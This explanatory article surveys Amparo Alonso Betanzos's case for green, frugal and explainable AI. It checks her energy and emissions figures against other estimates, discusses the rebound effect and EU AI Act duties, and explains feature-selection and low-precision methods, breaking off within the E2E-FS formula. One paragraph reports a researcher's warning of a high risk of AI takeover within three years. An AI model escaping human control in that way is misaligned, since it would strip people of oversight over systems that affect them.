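# Amparo Alonso Betanzos on green, sustainable and explainable artificial intelligence

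## Who Alonso Betanzos is and what she argues

Amparo Alonso Betanzos is a Spanish computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs find patterns in data instead of following rules written by a programmer. She is a professor at the University of A Coruña, in north-western Spain, and a researcher at CITIC, the university's centre for information technology research. She also coordinates LIDIA, the university's AI research laboratory, according to *Amparo Alonso*, a short biography from the regional government, the Xunta de Galicia. She presided over the Spanish Association for Artificial Intelligence from 2013 to 2021 and joined the Spanish government's AI advisory council in 2020, according to *Inteligencia Artificial verde y responsable* (2024), an invitation from Spain's academy of sciences, the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas,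 Físicas y Naturales, to her inaugural lecture there. In 2026 she won the José García Santesmases national informatics prize. The jury valued her work towards scalable, explainable and sustainable AI, Rivas Núñez (2026) reported in *La catedrática de la UDC Amparo Alonso, Premio Nacional de Informática*.

Alonso Betanzos argues publicly that AI should use less data, computation and energy, and that people should be able to understand and control it. Other people often make these two demands separately, but she holds that smaller, more carefully designed systems help meet both.

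### Green, red and frugal AI

A machine-learning model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets those numbers by running examples through the formula and correcting its errors. Inference is each later use of the trained model, such as answering a question or recommending a film. Both use electricity, and generally use more as the number of parameters grows.

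Red AI is research that seeks accuracy through ever more data and computation, with little regard for the resources used, while green AI also counts computation, energy and emissions. Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge, Noah Smith and Oren Etzioni introduced both terms in *Green AI* (2020), which Alonso Betanzos cites in her chapter of *Ingeniería de la inteligencia artificial responsable*, a book she edited with Peña and colleagues (2026). Suppose that one model classifies 95.0% of images correctly and another classifies 95.3% but uses ten times the energy. A researcher who looks only at accuracy publishes the second model as the winner. A green AI researcher reports accuracy and energy use for both models, and then has to argue that the extra 0.3 points justify the extra energy.

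In that sense, even a huge model could count as green AI if its makers disclosed and justified the computation it used. Alonso Betanzos and her colleagues ask for more. *A review of green artificial intelligence* (Bolón-Canedo, Morán-Fernández and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, describes green AI as producing accurate results without increasing the amount of computation. In her academy lecture that year, she added smaller models and greater transparency to the description. Transparency is a substantial addition because a program can use little computation and still be hard for its users to understand.

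The review also divides the field by purpose into green-in AI, which makes AI systems themselves more efficient, and green-by AI, which uses AI to reduce environmental harm in other fields. In a later article, *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Alonso Betanzos (2025) gave predicting extreme weather, optimising electricity grids and monitoring deforestation as examples of green-by AI. The two aims can conflict. A model that reduces losses in a national grid does well on green-by but badly on green-in if it uses a lot of power itself. It helps the climate only if the emissions it avoids in the grid exceed those from building and running it.

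In her talks she more often uses the term "frugal AI", which she defines as AI designed to work efficiently with limited resources. Its emphasis differs a little from that of green AI. For example, a rural clinic with one ordinary computer needs a frugal system even if its electricity is clean.

### The argument for smaller models

Her lecture on 6 March 2024 began with the history of AI, which she said had succeeded through increasingly accurate and complex models. As the models grew, they became harder to understand and took more energy to train and run, and she cited forecasts of a steep rise in energy use. She proposed better data, models that run efficiently on small devices, and lower energy use throughout. She also called AI simply a tool and said that society is responsible for using it properly, according to CITIC's *Amparo Alonso joins the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas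 y Naturales* (2024).

Since then she has taken the argument to engineers and business audiences. Her October 2024 talk at a technology summit in A Coruña was titled "AI on a Budget: Frugal and Sustainable", and she told the audience that "Innovation doesn't have to be expensive", as CITIC's *Researcher Amparo Alonso Advocates for Sustainable and Effective AI for Social Development* (2024) reported. She ended a 2025 keynote, in *Empowering AI through frugality*, with four expected benefits: less environmental damage, wider access, the ability to work under constraints, and trust. In an undated set of Spanish slides, she adds technological sovereignty and calls frugal AI a strategic and ethical decision. Slides leave out most of the reasoning, so the link between small models and each benefit needs explaining.

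Smaller models and datasets save energy mainly by reducing computation. The work of a training run is roughly the arithmetic for one example, times the number of examples, times the number of passes over them, and developers usually repeat the run with different settings. Halving both the parameters and the examples of a typical neural network cuts the work to about a quarter. The saving at inference is smaller, but it recurs with every use. However, people may use a model more once it is cheaper. In her keynote, Alonso-Betanzos put the price of a million tokens (word fragments) of output at $60 for an OpenAI model and $2.19 for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese rival. A customer who pays about a twenty-seventh of the price has good reason to ask for more. Efficiency lowers the energy used per answer, but the total also depends on demand, so the environmental benefit depends on demand not growing enough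 to cancel the savings.

Wider access follows more directly. In the keynote, Alonso Betanzos compared GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 1.5 billion parameters that cost about $50,000 to train, with PaLM, a 2022 model with 540 billion parameters that cost $8 million. A university department might be able to afford the first, but hardly any could afford the second. When progress requires that much money, the people who can pay choose the research questions. In the review, Bolón-Canedo and colleagues write that under green AI "any researcher with a laptop can perform high-quality research" without renting costly cloud servers. This is true of much machine learning where the task is well defined and the dataset modest, including much of the work by Alonso Betanzos's own group. But a laptop is not enough to train a general-purpose language model from scratch, so a researcher with only a laptop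 who wants to study such models still depends on whoever built them.

Scarcity can also mean a lack of bandwidth, modern hardware or data. A model small enough for a phone or a sensor can run where people collect the data, which engineers call edge computing, and needs no permanent connection to a data centre. Personal records can also stay on the device, which helps protect privacy. Alonso Betanzos observes in her 2025 article that many developing countries have little data of their own, and that models trained on data from rich countries perform poorly in other cultural and economic settings. Methods that learn from small samples would let people in those countries train models on local data, though that conclusion does not appear in the article. Its remedies for inequality between countries are global partnerships, shared resources and investment in education. The case for frugal methods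 as a further remedy comes from the talks.

The step from small models to trust is the weakest of the five, at least as a general rule. Alonso Betanzos distinguishes transparency, which concerns how a system operates (its data, algorithms and processes), from explainability, which means that people can get clear reasons for a particular result, such as being refused a loan. She argues that accuracy has often required complex models with numerous parameters and processing layers, so it is hard to say how the inputs led to the outputs even when both are known. A model with twelve parameters is easier to read than one with twelve billion, but nobody can read even a neural network with a hundred thousand, so cutting a billion parameters to a hundred million does not make a model easier to understand. She lists three ways forward in the article: simpler models, algorithms that are interpretable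 by nature, and techniques that give insight into complex models. The third does not require a small model.

Her keynote recommends small, well-curated datasets, which are easier to inspect for bias than data scraped from the whole web. Her article, however, recommends more diverse data to protect against unfair results, and a small dataset may include too few people from a minority for the model to treat them well. Deliberate curation can reconcile the two recommendations, but simply using less data will not.

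Technological sovereignty is the ability of a country or region to build and run the systems it relies on. Her premise is economic, and in the 2025 article she gives private AI investment in 2023 as €62.5 billion in the United States, €9 billion in the European Union and United Kingdom together, and €7.3 billion in China. (In CITIC's account of the 2024 lecture, China leads investment in AI, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless that account includes public money.) Countries that cannot keep up lose their specialists to places with better opportunities, then import the technology and come to depend on the exporters. If good systems needed less capital, a hospital or ministry could train one on machines it owns, inspect it and alter it, and no foreign supplier could withdraw it or change its terms. This would reduce Europe's dependence but not end it, because Europe would still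 import most of the chips.

The strongest version of the argument does not depend on any forecast of AI's energy use, because someone who thinks the environmental alarm is exaggerated could still want small models for access, local use or independence. But all five benefits require the small model to be good enough for the job. If a larger model diagnoses more tumours correctly, a doctor will want a strong reason to choose the smaller one. Whether frugal methods are good enough has to be tested by experiment for each task.

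### Present harms and who should decide

Alonso Betanzos argues that the main dangers of AI are already present. One slide of her keynote lists privacy, bias, manipulation, exhaustive surveillance, responsibility, sustainability and technological monopoly, and calls them "real true problems now". The 2025 article gives concrete examples of several. On privacy, she imagines that the medical file of someone who has recovered from cancer leaks, which could affect whether an insurer will cover that person. She writes that people should have consented to each clearly specified use of their data, and that those who hold the data must secure it against anyone else.

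Her example of bias is an American hospital algorithm that used past spending on each patient to predict who would need extra medical attention. Because of economic disparities, the health system had frequently spent less on black patients than on white patients in similar health, so the algorithm favoured white patients. Researchers identified the fault in 2019, and a correction then reduced the bias by 80%. The bias arose because the designers used spending as a convenient substitute for medical need, not because anyone had programmed a preference for white patients. The case supports her view that auditors must examine data and design choices as well as results. It also shows that making algorithms more frugal is not enough, since a smaller algorithm using the same spending figures would have made the same mistake.

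In her 2026 chapter, Alonso Betanzos argues that developers judge AI almost entirely by technical performance. She notes that most studies proposing ethical measures focus on fairness, and that those measures are largely limited to structured data such as tables. Explainability, accountability and sustainability still lack objective, widely accepted measures. She writes that what cannot be measured can hardly be governed; a regulator who wants to hold a company to clear explanations or low emissions needs a number, or at least a repeatable test. Her technical research supports her political argument, since her group develops such measures as well as models that need less computation.

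Monopoly worries her for a different reason. A few companies own the computers, the data and much of the talent, so when they make decisions about products, they also decide how everyone else will live and work. In September 2026 she insisted that people should decide as soon as possible what type of AI they want, and said that "we cannot let the technology companies run this" (El Español, *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?*, 2026). In her keynote she asks for companies and public authorities to have ethical codes, and for citizens to be better informed and more critical. Codes of conduct are a fairly mild answer to a monopoly, because a dominant company can write its own and ignore it. In her article she goes further and calls for ethical governance, international cooperation and policies to spread the economic gains of AI.

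She has worked on such policies herself. According to CITIC's *HispanIA 2040 sets priorities for ethical and sustainable AI* (2025), she contributed as an expert to HispanIA 2040, a report on what AI means for Spain's long-term challenges, and the prime minister attended its launch in January 2025. That November she analysed Spain's national AI strategy before about 200 people at a seminar on ethics in Santiago de Compostela. CITIC's *Amparo Alonso analyses the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) reports that she and the other speakers agreed on the need for people-centred AI, with robust governance and education that fosters critical thinking.

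When Alonso Betanzos accepted the national prize in November 2026, she said that society needs powerful and innovative AI, "but not at any price", according to Código Cero's *Amparo Alonso recibe o Premio Nacional de Informática José García Santesmases* (2026). She asked for AI that is responsible by design and explainable "when we need it", and above all for AI that people can "understand, adapt and control". The phrase "when we need it" leaves room for opaque systems where little is at stake, while still requiring explanations in cases such as a diagnosis or a refused loan. She hoped that AI's future would depend as much on what people decide it should do as on what it can do.

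Other researchers would put the danger of an AI takeover first. Forbes Australia reported that in the same month Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw a high risk of one within three years. On that view, keeping the most capable systems under human control is more urgent than addressing their electricity bills or market shares.

### The Inditex chair and models of public acceptance

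Alonso Betanzos's co-author Verónica Bolón, the first author of the 2024 review, directs the Inditex-UDC Chair of AI in Green Algorithms, which now carries out much of CITIC's green AI work. The university (UDC) runs the chair with Inditex, the Galician clothing group that owns Zara. It is one of 21 chairs that the Spanish government granted under its National Artificial Intelligence Strategy, and 16 of its 20 team members are at CITIC (CITIC, 2025). Green AI in the accounting sense depends on knowing how much energy a program uses. In one of the chair's public lectures, Coral Calero, a professor at the University of Castilla-La Mancha, explained that a developer can either install software that estimates this or attach a meter that records the machine's actual draw (CITIC, 2025).

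On 25 and 26 November 2025 the chair held its First Symposium on Green Artificial Intelligence, which more than 200 people attended in person or online. CITIC's *The future of AI is green* (2025) reports 36 submissions and describes prizes for the best green-in work, green-by work, and critical work on ethical, social or economic questions. Ricardo Vinuesa of the University of Michigan told the symposium that AI could help to achieve 134 of the targets under the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals and might hinder 59. Since there are only 169 targets, some must be in both groups. A government official was to present the National Programme on Green Algorithms on the second day. CITIC had earlier described its green AI research as in line with the national plan for green algorithms, which suggests shared aims more than formal control.

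Alonso Betanzos spoke at the symposium about both sides of the field. On green-in, she discussed frugal models. On green-by, she discussed how trust among citizens, communication by institutions and social influence affect whether people accept sustainable public policies. For example, a city can lose even an excellent low-traffic zone at the next election. This line of research includes the European project SMARTEES and uses agent-based models, which are computer simulations of many individuals who influence one another.

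To build one, researchers create a population of simulated residents, called agents, and give each of them characteristics such as age, car ownership, an opinion of the plan and a level of trust in the council. Survey answers can supply realistic values. The researchers then connect the agents in a network of neighbours, friends and colleagues, and write a rule for how an agent's opinion changes after contact with others or with an official message. The program applies the rule to everyone, records how many now support the plan, and repeats this for as many simulated weeks as the researchers want. Next, they change one condition, such as holding the public consultation earlier, and run the simulation again. Because who meets whom is partly random, they compare averages over many runs.

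A simple invented rule shows why trust matters so much. Let opinions go from 0 (firmly against) to 1 (firmly in favour), and let each agent's new opinion be a weighted average:

new opinion = (*a* × own opinion) + (*b* × neighbours' average) + (*c* × council's message), where *a* + *b* + *c* = 1.

Suppose a resident's opinion is 0.4, her neighbours' average is 0.3 and the council's message is 1. If she trusts the council moderately, with weights of 0.5 on her own opinion, 0.3 on her neighbours' and 0.2 on the council's, her opinion moves to 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.20 = 0.49. If she barely trusts it, with weights of 0.65, 0.3 and 0.05, her opinion stays at 0.26 + 0.09 + 0.05 = 0.40. In the first case, her more favourable opinion also influences her neighbours in the next round, so the effect of a small difference in trust can spread through a district.

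The answer depends on the rule, and a rule can reproduce what happened in one town for the wrong reasons. Researchers gain more confidence in a model built on one town's history when it also predicts what happened in another. A council could use such a simulation to discover that residents distrust it and that it should consult them sooner. It could also use it to find the message that will quieten opposition to a bad plan, which comes close to the manipulation that Alonso Betanzos counts among the harms of AI today. She describes the goal as AI that is "energy-efficient, socially acceptable", which leaves open who judges what is acceptable. Her remarks about technology companies suggest that she would want citizens themselves to do so.

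## The energy case for smaller models

Alonso Betanzos supports her environmental argument with figures on the electricity and water that AI uses and the carbon it emits. Most of the figures in her 2025 keynote slides come from real estimates, though several are old and a few are inconsistent with each other. Her most dramatic figure, a forecast that AI could use more than 30% of the world's energy by 2030, is at least ten times higher than current projections.

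### Measuring energy and emissions

Energy is power multiplied by time. A chip that draws 700 watts, or 0.7 kilowatts, for ten hours uses 7 kilowatt-hours (kWh). A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a thousand kWh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for countries, is a billion kWh. Emissions are the energy used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the electricity, which is the carbon dioxide released per kWh.

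DeepSeek published enough about its V3 language model to allow a rough calculation. Training took 180,000 hours of chip time for each trillion tokens of text, according to the company's own account, which Mytton quotes in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*. Suppose that every chip drew 700 watts, its rated maximum, and that the rest of the equipment and the cooling added 40%:

180,000 hours × 0.7 kW × 1.4 ≈ 176,000 kWh, or 176 MWh

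176,000 kWh × 0.42 kg of CO2 per kWh ≈ 74 tonnes of CO2

The carbon intensity of 0.42 kg is typical of a grid that burns a lot of gas and coal. On a mostly nuclear or hydroelectric grid, at perhaps 0.05 kg, the same computation would release about 9 tonnes.

Each of these numbers can be wrong. Chips do not always draw their maximum power, and overheads differ greatly between buildings. Cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient large data centre and over 30% in a less efficient company-owned one, according to the International Energy Agency's *Energy demand from AI* (April 2025). Carbon intensity changes by the hour, and a company that buys renewable energy certificates may report much lower emissions than its local grid would suggest. The University of Cambridge notes that technology companies' self-reported emissions are contested for reasons like this, and that some independent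 reporting puts the true figures much higher. Most estimates for a model also cover only the final training run, leaving out failed experiments and chip manufacturing.

### The figures for GPT-3 and the world's data centres

In her slides, Alonso-Betanzos says that training GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, used 1,300 MWh of electricity and 700,000 litres of water and emitted 552 tonnes of CO2. The electricity and CO2 figures match those in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021), which estimates 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes. That is about 0.43 kg of CO2 per kWh, roughly the American average at the time. *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li et al., 2023) gives the same water figure, which covers only water that evaporates at the data centre. Including the water power stations use to generate the electricity raises the estimate to 5.4 million litres.

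The comparisons beside these figures are less reliable. They are the annual energy use of 126 Danish homes and a distance of 700,000 km, apparently by car. But 552 tonnes over 700,000 km is 790 grams per kilometre, several times what an ordinary car emits. Both comparisons seem to come from *Carbontracker* (Anthony, Kanding and Selvan, 2020), which estimated about 190 MWh and 85 tonnes. The slide therefore appears to combine two estimates that differ by a factor of nearly seven.

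These figures all describe a six-year-old model, but they remain useful as a worked example because companies have published so little about the training of more recent models.

Her figure for the world's data centres, 416 TWh a year, is older still and almost certainly describes 2015. Bawden (2016), in *Global warming*, reported that data centres had used 416.2 TWh in the previous year, about 3% of the world's electricity and well above Britain's 300 TWh. The slide has the same total and percentage, and also a comparison with the UK ("40% more"). The figure was probably too high even for 2015. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, lists later research that found around half as much, 193 TWh for 2010 and 205 TWh for 2018.

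By coincidence, the total is about right for a more recent year, 2024, when the IEA estimated that data centres used around 415 TWh. That was 1.5% of the world's electricity, so the 3% on the slide is about double the true share.

### The forecast of 30%

The forecast appears in slightly different forms in three sources. According to the abstract of her March 2024 lecture, published by the Real Academia de Ciencias Exactas, Físicas y Naturales, AI may be responsible for more than 30% of the planet's energy consumption in 2030. CITIC's *Amparo Alonso participates in GECCO 2025 with a keynote on efficiency* (2025), about a July 2025 talk, repeats this forecast on the condition that current trends continue unchecked. In the 2025 slides, the 30% applies to data centres in general, whose electricity demand is forecast to multiply by 15.

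These versions confuse AI with data centres, and electricity with energy. Data centres also store files, stream films and run ordinary websites, so AI accounts for only part of their electricity use. Electricity is only part of the energy people use, most of which still comes from burning fuel directly in engines, boilers and furnaces. Journalists also confuse electricity with energy. In 2025 the IEA projected that data centres would use just under 3% of the world's electricity by 2030, but The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025) reported this as about 3% of "global energy".

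None of the three versions names a source for the figure, which may come from a forecast about something broader. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology*, Andrae and Edler (2015) calculated that communication technology, including networks and personal devices, could use up to 51% of the world's electricity by 2030 in the worst case. Forecasts from that period have proved inaccurate. Mytton mentions a peer-reviewed article from the same year that predicted data centres would use 1,200 TWh by 2020, several times what they actually used.

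The IEA's newest projection, from November 2026, is that data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). That scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, 2026). The projection has been fairly stable, with earlier figures of 945 TWh in April 2025 and 950 TWh a year later.

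The IEA forecasts global electricity demand of 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026, equates 13 exajoules with 3% of the energy that final users consume. Their total consumption of all forms of energy is therefore roughly 430 exajoules, or 120,000 TWh.

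| | World total | 30% of the total | 1,000 TWh as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 33,600 TWh | 10,080 TWh | 3.0% |
| All final energy | about 120,000 TWh | about 36,000 TWh | 0.8% |

Read literally, the forecast implies that AI will use more electricity in 2030 than the whole world is expected to use. Even if "energy" means electricity and "AI" means every data centre, the forecast is ten times too high. Data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and their consumption would need to grow by more than 80% a year to reach 10,080 TWh by 2030, compared with 17% growth in 2025.

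AI alone uses a smaller share, though nobody knows exactly how much. *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand*, from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), attributes about 10% of data centres' electricity use to AI and projects around 20% by 2030, which would be 200 TWh, or 0.6% of the world's electricity. That projection now looks low, since consumption in AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025.

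A second forecast in her slides, that AI would use as much electricity as Japan by 2026, has also proved wrong. It probably comes from an IEA projection of 620 to 1,050 TWh in 2026, which Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) quotes. But that range covered all data centres and cryptocurrencies as well as AI. On current projections, data centres as a whole will reach Japan's consumption around 2030.

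### Local strain on grids and water

If the lower figure is right, data centres will account for less than a tenth of the growth in electricity demand to 2030, and AI is not about to dominate the world's energy use. Her case then depends more on where and how data centres grow.

Data centres cluster, unlike electric cars, so a grid can run short in one district while the country has plenty. Their electricity consumption in Great Britain rose by 1.3 TWh, or 41%, between 2020 and 2024, according to the UK government's *Data centre electricity consumption in Great Britain 2020 to 2024*. Slough and Hillingdon, neighbouring places on the western edge of London, accounted for 1.1 TWh of that increase. The projects now under way are far bigger, though not all of them will go ahead. Fewer than 100 large AI sites would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand, according to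 a Chinese financial news report on the IEA's latest outlook, 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026).

Whether households then pay more depends on the local system. The IEA argues that new demand can raise prices where supply is tight, because extra power stations and cables cost money, but can lower them where there is spare capacity, because more customers share the fixed costs.

Data centres' CO₂ emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, Kitson (2026) reports in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, also drawing on the IEA's outlook. Emissions depend partly on location. Natural gas is expected to supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, and renewables around 70% in the European Union, while coal is expected to supply nearly half the electricity for AI data centres in China. Data centres would still produce only about 2% of the electricity sector's emissions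 in 2035. But most other sectors will probably be cutting their emissions by then, and Carbon Brief counts data centres among the few whose emissions are set to grow.

The global total for water can also be misleading. *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (Chua, 2026) describes a United Nations University study which found that AI data centres' water footprint could match the domestic needs of 1.3 billion people by the end of the decade. The 700,000 litres for GPT-3, by contrast, would fill less than a third of an Olympic swimming pool. Neither figure shows how much water a data centre takes from a town's own supply in a dry summer, which is what matters to the town.

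A smaller model helps most where electricity comes from polluting sources, the grid is at capacity or water is scarce. Running it on a phone instead of a server also moves its electricity use away from districts crowded with data centers.

### Does more computation buy only small gains?

Her argument also depends on the extra computation bringing too little benefit to justify it. One slide is headed "Marginal performance gains, exponential increase in CO2 emissions in training". The lines below the heading concern personalisation rather than AI as a whole. Personalisation requires a model to learn from the data of many individual users. The claim is plausible for a recommender system (software that predicts what each user will like). A model may need several times the computation to predict a diner's rating of a restaurant slightly better, and the diner would hardly notice the difference.

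General-purpose models, by contrast, have made large gains. Phan and colleagues (2025) introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of very difficult questions from many disciplines, and the best model scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, a rise of 66 points, although the two scores are not strictly comparable because the newer model could use tools.

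The same improvement in a model can look small or large depending on what is measured. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a model's average error in predicting text falls roughly in proportion to computation raised to the power of −0.05, so ten times the computation cuts the error by only about 11%. But suppose a problem takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve it in 12% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 98% of the time will solve it in 67%.

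Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, examined models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. They also found that growth in computation had contributed even more to overall performance. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the gain in efficiency depended on scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, has a larger advantage over its predecessor when both use more computation. Methods for small models had improved much more slowly.

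This complicates the frugal argument, since some of the best ideas for saving computation work mainly in large models. Neither study covers the newer models that reason at length before answering, so neither can separate the causes of the rise in scores on Humanity's Last Exam. According to the IEA, reasoning, video and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. The claim that more computation brings only marginal gains therefore holds for many narrow tasks, but not for the most capable general systems, which have improved greatly with more computation.

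### Does efficiency lower total energy use?

When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If the energy per answer halves and people ask for 40% more answers, total energy use still falls by 30%, but if they ask for three times as many, it rises by half. Such a rise is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in 1865.

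The best evidence against the paradox comes from before the AI boom. Electricity use by American data centres almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, but its growth slowed around 2007 while demand for digital services kept growing rapidly, according to IEA text that REGlobal reproduces. One reason was that companies moved their work to larger, more efficient centres. Worldwide, estimated consumption rose only 6%, from 193 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018. In 2016 the data-centre specialist Ian Bitterlin told Bawden that the industry was "a great example of the Jevons paradox", and analysts expected its consumption to treble within a decade. From a starting point of 416 TWh, that would have meant about 1,250 TWh in 2025, far above the actual 485 TWh. But if the true starting point was nearer 200 TWh, consumption has more than doubled since, mostly late in the period.

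More recently, however, the IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task had been falling at least tenfold each year. If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year. Yet electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025, because the number of users tripled and many of them turned to more demanding tasks.

Training shows the same pattern. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 0.3 trillion tokens, using over 4,000 MWh per trillion. DeepSeek-V3 needed 176 MWh per trillion on the rough estimate above, about a twenty-fifth as much. But DeepSeek used the savings to train a better model on 14.8 trillion tokens, nearly fifty times as many, so the whole run would have taken about 2,600 MWh, twice the total for GPT-3.

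Efficiency alone has not reduced AI's total consumption in recent years, but this does not prove that efficiency caused the growth. Investors were putting large sums into AI anyway, and the same number of users would have needed more electricity with less efficient models. Savings are more likely to last where something other than price limits use. A hospital that analyses 50,000 scans a year will not order many more because each analysis costs a cent less, whereas a company that runs AI agents continuously may well double their number. Reducing total consumption from the second kind of use would require a limit on energy or emissions, or a price high enough to discourage waste.

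### What European law requires

European law sets no such limit. Alonso Betanzos cites Article 28b(2)(d) in her 2025 slides and her later Spanish ones. It would have required providers of foundation models (large general-purpose models) to follow standards for reducing energy use and to make it possible to measure and log environmental impact. The article comes from the European Parliament's 2023 draft of the AI Act and never became law.

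The Act the EU adopted in 2024 requires much less. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, providers of general-purpose models must document each model's known or estimated energy consumption, and may estimate it from the computation used. They must provide this information to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request but need not publish it. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act also provides for technical standards on energy-efficient development and encourages voluntary codes of conduct on environmental impact.

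The duty to document energy use took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, dealt mainly with delaying the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the energy requirement. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report their energy and water use each year, but only for the whole building, not for each model. A customer comparing two commercial models still has no right under the Act to see how much energy either one used.

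## Methods that use less data and computation

In her keynote, Alonso-Betanzos divides the techniques of frugal AI into those that reduce the data and those that reduce the computation needed for learning. The first group includes feature selection, positive-unlabelled learning, active learning (the program picks which examples a person should label) and few-shot learning (the program learns from a handful of examples). The second includes smaller models, arithmetic with fewer digits, and ways of reusing or updating a model instead of starting again.

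### Choosing features by mutual information

Feature selection keeps the input variables that help a prediction and discards the rest. A hospital may hold 500 measurements on each patient, most of them useless for predicting any one disease. Trying every subset of that many features is impossible, because *m* features have 2^*m* − 1 non-empty subsets, about a million for 20 features and more than 10^150 for 500. Filter methods avoid this search by scoring each feature against the outcome before training a model and keeping those with the best scores.

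A common score is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the class:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Here p(x,y) is the share of cases with feature value x and class y, p(x) is the share with feature value x, and p(y) is the share with class y. If the feature and class are unrelated, p(x,y) equals p(x) × p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the score is zero.

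Suppose that four of eight patients have a disease, and that a test is positive for three of the ill patients and one of the healthy ones. The joint counts are 3, 1, 1 and 3. Half the patients are ill and half test positive, so p(x) × p(y) is always 1/4:

I = 2 × (3/8) × log₂(1.5) + 2 × (1/8) × log₂(0.5) = 0.439 − 0.250 ≈ 0.19 bits

A perfect test would score 1 bit.

A method that scores features one at a time can select duplicates. A temperature in Celsius and the same temperature in Fahrenheit get equal scores, though the second adds no information. A method called mRMR (minimum redundancy, maximum relevance) therefore subtracts from each candidate's score its average mutual information with the features already chosen. It repeats these comparisons after every choice, which is slow with thousands of features. Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026), in *KGroups*, sorted features into groups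 with similar scores and kept the best one from each group. On 14 biological datasets, their method predicted about as well as mRMR and ran up to 821 times faster, so a better selection procedure can save a lot of computation without any change to the arithmetic.

### Counting with fewer bits

Computers usually store each number in 64 bits. Shorter numbers need less memory and simpler circuits, but they create ties between scores. With four bits after the binary point, scores move in steps of 1/16, or 0.0625. The test above scores 0.1887, which rounds to 0.1875. Another feature that scores 0.20 also rounds to 0.1875, so the program can no longer rank the two. With eight fractional bits, the steps shrink to 1/256 and the scores round to 0.1875 and 0.1992.

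This simplifies the published procedure, which rounds earlier. The program counts how often each value occurs and looks up the logarithm of the resulting probability in a table of rounded values. When the total reaches the largest number the chosen bits can hold, the program halves the counters. Each score therefore contains several small errors, which may add up or cancel.

Alonso Betanzos's slides outline a test of this idea on two datasets: LED-500, with 200,000 examples and 500 features, and Gisette, with 6,000 examples and 5,000 features. The classifier, 3-nearest-neighbour, gives each new case the majority class among the three most similar known cases. Five-fold cross-validation splits the data into five parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other four. The test probably comes from *Feature selection with limited bit depth mutual information for portable embedded systems*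 (2020), by Morán-Fernández, Sechidis and colleagues, including Alonso Betanzos and Bolón-Canedo. They concluded that a small number of bits was enough to come close to 64-bit performance on several synthetic and real datasets.

How far precision can be reduced depends on the data. In the group's early experiments, 16-bit calculations gave the same ranking of features as 64-bit ones. The group later tested 17 microarray datasets, which record the activity of thousands of genes, often in fewer than 100 patients. With 8 bits, the top genes were nearly the same as with 64 and classification was practically equivalent, but with 4 bits the top genes were quite different and classification was significantly worse. Rounding affected ranking by mutual information alone less than it affected mRMR, which combines more rounded terms.

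Colleagues at CITIC have continued this work without Alonso Betanzos as an author. *Logarithmic division for green feature selection* (Suárez-Marcote, Morán-Fernández and Bolón-Canedo, 2023) combined fixed-point numbers with a form of division that needs less computation, and found no significant loss of information. *Breaking boundaries* (Morán-Fernández, Blanco-Mallo and colleagues, 2025) extended low precision to conditional mutual information, which measures what a feature adds to those already known. It reports significant savings in memory and energy, with accuracy close to that of 64 bits.

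Numbers with fewer bits save energy only if both the chip and the software use them. In *Data-Centric Green AI*, Verdecchia, Cruz and colleagues (2022) point out that scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, automatically converted all data to 64 bits. An eight-bit method would save little or nothing on a laptop running such software, but it is much better suited to a fitness tracker with a purpose-built chip.

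### Selecting features while a network trains

In *E2E-FS*, Cancela, Bolón-Canedo and Alonso-Betanzos (2020) made feature selection part of model training, whereas a filter scores features independently of the model that will use them. The final version appeared in an IEEE journal in 2023, according to the Universidade da Coruña.

E2E-FS gives each feature a mask value γ between 0 and 1 and multiplies the feature by it. All the masks start at 1, so at first the network sees everything. Training then reduces two quantities together: the network's prediction error, and a penalty that reaches zero only when exactly *M* features remain. With the default settings, the penalty is:

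penalty = Σ γ(1 − γ) + 2 × |*M* − Σ γ|

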